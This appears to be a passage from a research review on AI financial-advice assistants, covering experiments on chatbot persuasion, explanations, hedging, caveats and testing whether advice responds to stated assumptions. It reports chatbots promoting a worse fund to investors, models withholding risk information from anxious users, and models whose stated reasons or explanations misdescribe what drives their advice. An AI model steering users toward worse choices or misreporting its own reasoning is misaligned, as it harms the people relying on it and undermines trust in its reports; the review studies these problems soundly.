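*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured people's decisions in a German experiment. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units of experimental money on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

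If someone invests *x* units per period, with a purchase charge of *c* and a final fee of *f*, her final value is proportional to

(*x* − *c*)(1 − *f*)

The first fund is better with 50 units invested (43.7 versus 42.7), but the second is better with 80 (71.8 versus 71.0). The break-even amount is about 67 units, regardless of market returns. The amount invested was therefore the decisive assumption, and every investor had chosen that amount before seeing the exact fees.

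Of 300 investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Other investors first talked to a chatbot adviser that the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
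| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant earning commission | 80% | 49% |
| Working financial adviser earning commission | 82% | 38% |

Each of the first three rows covers 600 investors. The last covers only 200, so its comparison with the chatbots is less certain.

Greater financial literacy did little to protect investors from bad chatbot advice. Investors for whom the fund with the lower percentage fee was better tended to be more financially literate, and 88% of them chose correctly on their own, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among investors for whom the other fund was better, 28% chose correctly on their own, and between 74% and 86% did when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

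Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, and this made no detectable difference. However, the disclosure didn't give the size of the bonus or name the fund that would trigger it. It also appeared together with the bank's name, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar finding by Salvi and colleagues (2026) that labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell them.

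With average returns, picking the wrong fund cost an investor less than 10 pence, so investors had little reason to do the calculations. People may check more carefully when choosing a real pension, though the British trial gives no strong reason to expect this.

### How explanations can hide a mistake

An explanation could help a user catch an error, but it can also direct her attention to the wrong place. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this for the FCA with 8,860 British adults. Participants judged five decisions on imaginary credit applications and earned money for correct answers. The researchers warned everyone that the algorithm could make errors.

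Two of the decisions were correct, and over 90% of participants accepted them. The other three were wrong rejections. In one, the algorithm had a false record of a debt collection. In another, it relied entirely on past debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out important facts, including an income of £280,000. The table shows how many people challenged each error, by the explanation they saw.

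| Explanation | False record | Reliance on one factor | Missing factors | Confident they could challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the factors it used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Those factors, with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

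Listing all the data made the false record slightly harder to spot, perhaps because there was more to read, but it made flawed logic much easier to challenge. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether the rule was sensible. The experiment wasn't designed to test that idea. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether giving one is better than giving none.

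When an assistant shows its working, users may still miss what the calculation leaves out. In the rent-or-buy example, the simplified formula left out future rent increases. A user who sees the formula may check that 80% of $400,000 is $320,000 and feel reassured, without noticing that rent increases are missing. The assistant should state the most important omission in words: "This doesn't allow for your rent going up."

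Showing sources may be more useful than explaining an answer. In later research by Kim and colleagues, as summarised by Zheng and colleagues, explanations could increase people's reliance on a model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask a follow-up question.

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes FCA pilots of language models that give another reason to test explanations on users. In one pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of financial terms. FCA staff scored more than 90% of the definitions 4 or 5 out of 5, and the best ones suited a reading age of about 9 or 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the originals.

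But clear text didn't guarantee good choices. In the other pilot, people chose a savings account with the help of a question-and-answer page, a chatbot or both. Those who had only the chatbot picked the right account less often than the other groups, even if they used it a lot. Unlike a real assistant, the chatbot accepted only preset questions, so the result is better evidence about that interface than about chatbots in general.

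### What people report and what they do

Asking users whether they liked a disclosure would have given the wrong answer in several of these experiments.

| Experiment | What people reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues, chatbot with no stated owner | Satisfaction averaged 4.1 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.8 when it promoted the worse one | 87% chose the better fund in the first case and 34% in the second |
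| Belton and colleagues | Confidence was 4 to 6 points higher among people who saw the algorithm's factors | Their judgements were 3 to 7 points less accurate |
| Ahmed and colleagues | People who saw a chatbot were keener to use one for financial decisions | People with only a chatbot chose the right account less often |
| Zheng and colleagues | General trust was the same whether or not the assistant asked questions first | People accepted more of the flawed answers after questions |

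A company that judges its assistant by satisfaction scores could easily keep a disclosure that makes decisions worse. It would learn more by giving some test users a recommendation that doesn't fit them and counting how many follow it.

### Hedges, ranges and exact figures

The basic experiments on hedging used older models or invented answers, and most of their questions were factual. They show how people read uncertain language, and that has probably changed less than the models have.

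People respond strongly to small changes in wording. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Reliance also differed between near-synonyms, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, the gaps between similar phrases may be partly chance, but the gap between 4% and 92% is too large for chance to explain.

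The effect of a hedge may also depend on whose doubt it expresses. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered difficult medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

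The search engine in that experiment was wrong half the time, and the researchers attached the hedges at random. Almost any reason to doubt it would have improved people's answers. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, random hedging would mostly drive people away from correct answers.

Hedges therefore need to match how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly ordinary model answers do this. The researchers asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were correct, then compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned internally.

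One measure is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people reading the models' normal explanations scored about 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

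Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected the cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

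Those results show that hedging is not enough, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one. An adviser that says "I'm not sure about your Social Security benefit at 62" helps more if it adds "so check the figure on your statement".

More recent work suggests that models still don't hedge reliably. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which phrases such as "I think" and "probably" didn't track a model's real certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research including Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Someone frightened about losing her home might therefore get less information about risk than someone who is just curious.

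Numbers avoid some of the ambiguity of words. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested how a total of 5,780 people responded to uncertainty about facts such as unemployment and immigration figures. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. These results suggest that an assistant can give a range without looking incompetent, although the participants were reading about statistics and had no decision to make.

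Ranges may also encourage people to think. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which people valued houses with the help of an AI system. People slowed down and thought more analytically when the system showed its uncertainty as a set of dots, each standing for an equally likely price. But Kim and colleagues warn that people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty.

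Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people take a precise number as a sign that the person giving it is confident. A retiree may therefore trust "$26,790 a year" more than "about $27,000".

### General warnings and specific conditions

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes, but the evidence that such warnings change decisions is weak. In the British trial, researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution, and three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem still reported following it. In the FCA's credit experiment, despite a warning about errors, about half or more of each group failed to notice the missing factors. Neither study had a group without a warning, so people might have done even worse without one.

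The end of the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests why. The researchers explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

| What people remembered | How often they had accepted the flawed paragraph |
|---|---|
| Noticing the specific mistake | 24% |
| Suspecting that something was wrong | 90% |
| Noticing no problem | 92% |

A vague suspicion made almost no difference to what people did. A general disclaimer can create only that kind of suspicion, because it gives the reader nothing specific to check. People who remember acting on a mistake are more likely to report having noticed it, which weakens the comparison, but the gap is very large.

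A reader can check a caveat like "This flips if you move within five years" against her own plans. None of these experiments compared a caveat like that with a general disclaimer. Kapadia and colleagues recommend that financial assistants make their assumptions transparent, but they didn't test this either. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, in the FCA's cost-of-credit experiment, seeing the total in pounds improved people's choices far more than an explanation of APR did.

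In a simple, direct test, researchers could give people the same recommendation to buy a home with no caveat, with a general disclaimer or with the five-year condition. Half the participants would play buyers who expect to move in three years, and half would play buyers who expect to stay for fifteen. A good disclosure would lead the short-stay buyers to reject the advice without putting off the long-stay buyers. If researchers measured only how many people followed the advice overall, a disclaimer that put off both groups equally would look like a success.

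### The cost of caveats

People often reject good advice, and in one study they gave up their own answers about as readily for bad advice as for good. In that study, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for managing diabetes, first without help and then with an AI's suggestion. When their first answer was wrong and the AI suggested the right one, they switched to it in only 42% of cases. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong one in 46% of cases.

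A caveat that lowers reliance in every case can't fix that, and the debt consolidation example shows how much money it might cost borrowers. Suppose 100 people with the same $15,000 card debt ask whether to take the five-year loan. Lenders will offer 90 of them a rate of 12%, which saves each about $2,400, and the other 10 a rate of 20%, which costs each about $1,600. The assistant recommends the loan to everyone.

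| What the assistant adds | Who takes the loan | Total saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 100 | $200,000 |
| "This may be wrong, so be careful" | 80, if it puts off a fifth of each group | $160,000 |
| "Only if your rate is below 16.8%" | The 90 with the lower rate | $216,000 |

The general caveat leads two people to avoid a bad loan, saving them a total of $3,200, but it also leads 18 others to turn down a good one, losing them a total of $43,200. With these figures, the caveat would help on average only if the loan were wrong for more than 60% of the people who asked, and in that case the assistant shouldn't be recommending the loan to everyone.

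The specific condition does better because it separates the two groups. It could put off 7% of the people it should have encouraged and still do slightly better than adding nothing. These response rates are invented, and some real users would misread the condition or not know their own rate.

A strong warning is still worth giving despite its drawbacks when the loss would be ruinous, as it could be if the loan is secured on someone's home. The assistant should save its strongest wording for those cases.

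### Where to put the decisive assumption

These experiments support some practical choices, though none of them tested a complete list of assumptions in financial advice.

The recommendation itself should state the assumption that affects it most, as in "I'd retire at 62 only if your husband's pension continues after he dies," so that users who read nothing else still see it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people opened at least one source for only 46% of answers, and for 37% if the assistant had asked questions first. Many users would probably miss the pension assumption if it were behind a link.

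An assistant should also disclose what its answer depends on in its first reply, because the user may never send a second message. Investors in the German experiment could send up to ten messages, but most commonly they sent just one.

The recommendation probably needs only one condition, with the rest of the three to five main assumptions listed underneath, though no experiment here varied the number. The FCA's results suggest that a fuller list is only slightly worse when the error is a wrong figure, while a narrow one is much worse when something important is missing. That favours a short list with one extra line for the main thing the calculation leaves out. The assistant should cut general explanation to make room for that line, because longer answers raise people's confidence whether or not the answers are right.

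In a forecast, such as one of share returns, "nobody knows" is more accurate than "I'm not sure", which would imply that a better adviser could be sure. Impersonal hedges did, however, have weaker effects than first-person ones in the medical experiment.

Making the user confirm an assumption takes up her time, so the assistant should do it only when a wrong assumption would reverse the recommendation, she can check it, and the next step is hard to undo. For example, if she is about to resign, the assistant should have her confirm what it has assumed about her husband's pension.

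The assistant could ask, "According to his latest pension statement, what would you receive if he died first?" She would have to find the statement to answer properly. If she can't find it, the assistant should keep the recommendation conditional. A yes-or-no box is a poor way to ask because she may believe that the pension continues and tap "yes" without looking.

Clarifying questions can make people less careful afterwards, and asking her to confirm could also have that effect. When Chen and colleagues had an AI ask reflective questions about its own suggestions, people's answers didn't become significantly more accurate, although only 18 people tried that version. So after she replies, the assistant should show the figure it used and how that figure changed its advice: "You'd receive £6,000 a year from his pension, not the £12,000 I assumed, so I'd now wait before resigning." If she had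 written £600 a month, she would have a good chance of noticing the error.

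## Testing which facts move the advice and whether the stated reasons match

Telling a user that the advice depends on her husband's pension helps her only if the advice does depend on it. An assistant could name the pension as its decisive assumption and still recommend retiring whatever the pension pays. A tester can check by asking the same question twice, changing only whether the pension continues after the husband's death. If the advice stays the same, the assistant named the wrong assumption.

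### Why this needs no agreed right answer

Advisers reasonably disagree about how much of a 62-year-old's savings should be in stocks, because the answer depends on future returns. A test that marks 45% as right and 60% as wrong would mostly measure agreement with the person who wrote it. If the tester instead changes one fact and keeps the rest the same, they need to know only whether the advice should change and in which direction.

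| What the tester changes | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The advice stays nearly the same | The answer is partly luck |
| The wording of the request | The advice stays nearly the same | The model reacts to something irrelevant |
| She needs the money in two years instead of twenty | Fewer stocks | The model ignores her risk capacity |
| The mortgage rate rises from 6% to 7.4% | Buying looks worse | The model ignores the price of borrowing |
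| Her answer to the risk question moves one step | The advice moves the same way, by a moderate amount | The model ignores her answer, or relies on little else |

The top row matters for all the others, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of models' explanations tend to overlook this, and that removing a comma can change an answer. A tester should therefore send each version several times and count only changes larger than those between repeats of the same version.

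### When one answer outweighs the rest

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which facts affect the investment advice given by four OpenAI models: the older GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4. They invented 1,000 clients and asked each model to divide each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, Treasury bonds and savings accounts.

Older people tend to have more savings, so with real clients it is hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or to wealth. Ross and Lo used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the whole range of each fact while keeping the facts almost unrelated to one another. However, this method can produce unlikely people, such as a 25-year-old with $8 million in savings and an income of $15,000.

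They then fitted surrogate models, which are simpler statistical models that predict the assistant's advice from the client's facts. A surrogate shows how much each fact contributes to the prediction. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the facts' shares of the total, adding up to 1, the concentration is

*FC* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Suppose risk tolerance has a share of 0.7, and age, income and time horizon have 0.1 each. The concentration is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. If all four had equal shares, the concentration would be 0.25, the lowest possible value for four facts. A model that used only one fact would score 1. The measure means little if the surrogate predicts badly, so Ross and Lo report how well each surrogate fits. For GPT-4o's recommended share in stocks, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation, and the concentration was 0.78.

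The paper reports that, for most models, risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting how much the model put in stocks. The detailed results support that range for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but the two larger GPT-5.4 models fell slightly below it. This table shows risk tolerance's share for each model.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
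| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

GPT-5.4 weighted the client's details more evenly. Its cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets, which accounted for 30% of the influence. Income had little influence in most of the models.

A high concentration can be reasonable. Whether the client was saving for education had a share of 84% in GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, a category that presumably includes the college savings plan on the menu. This makes sense because a client with no education to pay for has no use for such a plan.

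Researchers disagree about whether relying on risk tolerance is a fault in advice about stocks. Fieberg and colleagues earlier found the same reliance in a wider set of models and, according to Ross and Lo, considered it broadly appropriate under standard portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that suitability rules also cover a client's capacity for loss. Their argument is stronger for anyone close to retirement. Two people may both call themselves aggressive investors, but one of them may need the money for a house next year.

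When required to search the web, all four models diversified more, and risk tolerance's share in GPT-4o's cash recommendations fell from 82% to 42%. But the three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios from GPT-5.4 rose from 0.36 to 0.43, possibly because the searches led it to the same current products each time.

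GPT-5.4's explanations did not show that its portfolios were less tailored to clients when it used search. Two other models compared the explanations it wrote with and without search for 100 clients. They judged the version with search better tailored in 37% of comparisons and equally tailored in 60%, so anyone who checked only the explanations would have concluded that search had helped.

Rounding is a smaller obstacle for testers. Without search, between 89% and 100% of the models' allocations were multiples of five. Rounding avoids false precision, but a model whose estimate moves from 41% to 42% will write 40% both times. To detect such an effect, a tester needs to change the input a lot or test many clients.

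### The same person on two different days

If one answer largely determines the recommended portfolio, any error in that answer directly affects the recommendation. In 2007 and 2009, the US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take. Among the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different statement the second time (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, *Same Person, Different Advice*, 2026).

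They then gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what percentage of the client's financial assets should be in stocks. Each profile appeared once with the household's 2007 answer to the risk question and once with its 2009 answer. Age, education, income and wealth stayed at their 2007 values in both versions.

| Model | Average change in stock share, all households | Average change if the answer differed | Same prompt sent twice |
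|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For the woman with $600,000, a change of 24 to 35 percentage points would move about $145,000 to $210,000 into or out of stocks because she ticked a different box. The last column shows that chance explains very little of this change.

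The two interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on 171 people in Basel and Berlin. These people had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still moved by 11 to 18 points on average. Rewriting the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was a fiduciary, made little difference to how far the advice moved.

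The researchers also described each of 100 households at every rating from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the recommended stock share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever the client's age or wealth.

Younger people got the least stable advice. The average swing was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also cap the stock share of older clients, which leaves younger ones a wider range.

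### How far the advice should move

A client's attitude to risk ought to affect her portfolio, so some movement is right. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much there would be if each model allowed for the unreliability of the answer. They used classical test theory, which treats an answer as the person's true attitude plus random error. The best estimate of the attitude is then

*t* = *m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*)

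where *x* is the answer she gave, *m* is the answer that her other facts would predict, and *λ* is how much of the difference between them to believe:

*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

Here *ρ* is the reliability of the answer, measured by the correlation between people's two answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. In the American survey, *ρ* was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so *λ* is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33.

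Suppose the four statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). The woman's age, income and wealth predict a 2, and she picks 3. An adviser using the formula would treat her attitude as 2.33. If she picked 2 the next time, the estimate would fall by a third of a point, to 2, so the advice would move a third as far as it would if the adviser took each answer at face value.

By this benchmark, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

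- Her answer is her true attitude plus an error unrelated to that attitude.
- The error is also unrelated to her other facts.
- The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two answers measures how reliable one answer is.
- When told that the answer is very reliable, a model responds as it would to her true attitude.

The last two assumptions are the most doubtful. If many people really changed their minds during the crisis, the answer is more reliable than 0.47 suggests. At a reliability of 0.8, higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of, six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly at the benchmark. The last assumption is hard to check because a model might already discount the answer without showing it. The evidence for the swings themselves is much firmer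 than the evidence that they are two or three times too large, because it depends on none of these assumptions.

### Warning the model or asking the client

The researchers tried the obvious remedy of telling the model that the answer is unreliable, by adding a note that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4 to 9 points for six of the models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

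But the note had a bad side effect. The models now advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold an average of 22% of their money in stocks, instead of 4%. For a client with $600,000, that is $132,000 instead of $24,000. The models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. That might be a useful correction for a client who had ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the preference of one who meant what she said.

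Adding the client's answers to three more questions about investing worked no better. The swing fell for most models, but so did the differences between clients, so the advice became steadier but also less personal.

Asking the client about the discrepancy worked far better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the model received the client's previous answer and a new one, one step away. The adviser asked which statement described her now and, if it was not the old one, whether she had changed her mind, misunderstood or was unsure. In one version the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement, and in another that she had changed her mind. The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, averaged over the seven models.

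| | She picked the wrong statement | She changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The model advises after the warning note | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The client answers the question first | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Ideally, the first column would be close to zero and the second would stay high. The warning note halved both because it gave the model no way to tell the two women apart. With the question, the model could tell them apart almost perfectly.

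This is a best case, as the researchers acknowledge. The clients gave clear scripted replies, and the models were given the question to ask. A real client might say "I don't know, I suppose I feel more nervous this week". Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the information itself. An assistant that stores dated memories could compare the client's earlier answer with the new one, ask once about the change, and record the reason.

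### Requests in users' own words

Both of those studies presented clients as tidy lists of facts, but real requests are vaguer. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 Americans write their own requests. On average, people used 43 words to describe their finances, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers used these requests to simulate people's lives from age 22 to 89. Each year, a simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers changed to fit. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns.

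Some details changed the advice as they should. When a request mentioned financial hardship, the recommended saving rate was about 10 percentage points lower than for otherwise similar requests. Mentions of inflation or recession raised the recommended saving rate by about 4 points and lowered the recommended share in stocks by about 2 points.

Other facts had too little influence because the model relied on rules of thumb. It recommended saving a multiple of 10% of income in 31% of cases, and a multiple of $5,000 in 34%. Over 98% of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings. An economic model that spreads spending over a lifetime almost never recommended withdrawals that low.

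GPT-5.2's advice failed most clearly after job losses. When income fell by about half, it advised cutting spending by about half as well, even for people with enough savings to avoid the cut. In the economic model, spending barely fell, because savings are meant to cover such gaps. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 every figure and asked directly for numbers, the share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell to 19%, but the response to losing a job hardly changed. Vague requests therefore explain only part of the problem. A longer prompt from the researchers, which mentioned life-cycle planning, did reduce the cut in spending.

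Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra followed similar patterns.

### Differences by gender and race

Requests written by women led to an average stock share about 3 percentage points lower than requests written by men, and to about 4% less wealth at age 60. This could be because women ask for different things, or because the model treats women differently. To test which, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each.

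In any one year, the model recommended a share in diversified stock funds that was 0.96 points lower when a woman had written the request, regardless of the label attached. Adding the label "I am a woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whether a man or a woman had written the request. About two-thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote, and the rest came from how the model responded to the stated gender. Labels stating the user's race had no detectable effect.

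When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a single comparison would not reveal an effect of half a point. They could detect the effect only because they compared thousands of replies. A user who tries both labels once and sees a difference can infer almost nothing about the effect of the label.

The two parts of the gap need different remedies. Men wrote more about stocks, and women wrote more about debt and safe savings. Advice that follows those differences may be right if they reflect what people want, and an assistant can check by asking everyone the same questions about time horizon and risk. The effect of the gender label is an undisclosed assumption. According to an article from MIT Sloan, the business school where Choukhmane works, this effect may reflect a reasonable guess, which the AI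 could ideally make explicit. But a user's attitude to risk is a preference, so the assistant should ask her about it instead of guessing from her gender.

Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude of the University of Georgia ran a smaller comparison with Gianni Nicolini, who teaches finance in Rome. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity the same three questions, changing only the race or gender of the person described. They used the free versions in August 2025, according to Quartz (2026), so the models tested are now old.

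Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, written for a university, reports that chatbots recommended emergency savings of between $19,500 and $37,500 for a 30-year-old earning $100,000 with a non-working spouse and two children. Claude recommended the highest amount and did not change it for any profile, while ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger reserves for women and African Americans. For a cautious investor with $300,000, DeepSeek put 75% in bonds if an African American man led the household and 30% if a white man or woman did.

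That 45-point gap is much larger than the variation Bakshi and colleagues or Choukhmane and colleagues saw in answers to identical prompts, though they tested other models. A tester would have to send DeepSeek each version many times to be confident that race caused the gap.

The chatbots agreed more about retirement. Peat writes that all seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year for every profile, though Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some profiles. Such agreement is weak evidence that the advice fits the client, because seven models can repeat the same rule of thumb. Morningstar's safe starting rate falls when the money has to last longer, so a tester could change the retiree's age from 67 to 57 and see whether the recommended rate changes.

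### Checking the assumption an assistant names

These tests show which facts change the advice. To test disclosure, the tester also asks the assistant which facts would change its advice, then compares the answer with the test results. The debt consolidation case works well because its break-even rate is known. If the woman makes only the required payments, the five-year loan costs less than her cards when its rate is below about 16.8%.

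1. Describe her debts, tell the assistant she expects a loan at about 12%, and ask whether she should take it.
2. Ask which assumption matters most to the recommendation, and at what value the recommendation would flip.
3. In a new conversation, set that input slightly beyond the stated value. The recommendation should flip.
4. In another new conversation, set it slightly short of the stated value. The recommendation should stay the same.
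5. Change the inputs that the assistant did not name, one at a time, and see whether any of them flips the recommendation.
6. Repeat every version several times.

The tests need new conversations because a model may simply act consistently with its earlier claim if that claim is still in the conversation. The inputs should also be slightly above or below the stated value. At the break-even rate a model could reasonably recommend either option, but at 16% or 18% the options already differ by several hundred dollars.

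| What the assistant says | What it does in new conversations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd say no above about 17%" | Recommends the loan at 16% and the cards at 18% | The disclosure is accurate |
| "I'd say no at 35%" | Already recommends the cards at 18% | True, but no help to someone offered 20% |
| "I'd say no above about 17%" | Still recommends the loan at 20% | The rate is not driving the advice as claimed |
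| "It depends on the rate" | Switches to the cards when told that the loan is secured on her home | It left out a decisive assumption |

An assistant can pass this test and still be wrong. If it says its recommendation flips at 25%, and the recommendation does flip there, the disclosure is honest even if the assistant miscalculated the threshold. Changing one input at a time, as in any one-way sensitivity analysis, can also miss the effects of changing several together.

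### How well models predict their own answers

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran a very similar test on seven models, the newest from 2025. In one task, they gave the model a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked whether it cost more than $1.5 million. They first collected the model's answers for all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew exactly where the answer changed. They then showed the model one house at a time and asked it to change the details so that its answer would be different.

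The models nearly always flipped the answer, but they did so by changing far too much. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change only about 15% of the time.

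A financial assistant that overshoots would tell the woman that it would advise against the loan at 35%, so she wouldn't know what it would advise at 20%. One that undershoots might say 13%, and she would turn down a 14% loan that the assistant would have recommended.

Randomness explains little of this. With Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed changes in the income task still failed under all 50 versions of the question the researchers tried. A more likely cause is that the models were not predicting their own answers. In the written reasoning the researchers examined, DeepSeek-R1 70B kept referring to the decision boundary of some other model. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

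*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found similar failures in other kinds of task. In one example, a model was asked to rewrite a maths problem about the weight of a box of sweets so that the answer was 25, but the correct answer to its new version was 22.

Larger models may be better at writing edits that flip their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that flipped the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability, but they compared models from different developers, while Kalyvas and colleagues compared sizes within two families. The ten open models are all older designs, so neither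 result shows how the best current models would do.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model state its main reasons before making the edit. The edits then more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but they flipped the model's answer less often. Asking an assistant to state its reasons first could therefore make its disclosure look better to a reader while making it less accurate. This is a good reason to test disclosures by changing inputs instead of having experts read them.

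### Whether stated reasons are any use

The evidence is more encouraging on the less demanding question of whether a model's reasons help people predict what it will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar person who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

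The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its reasons that other models' explanations lack.

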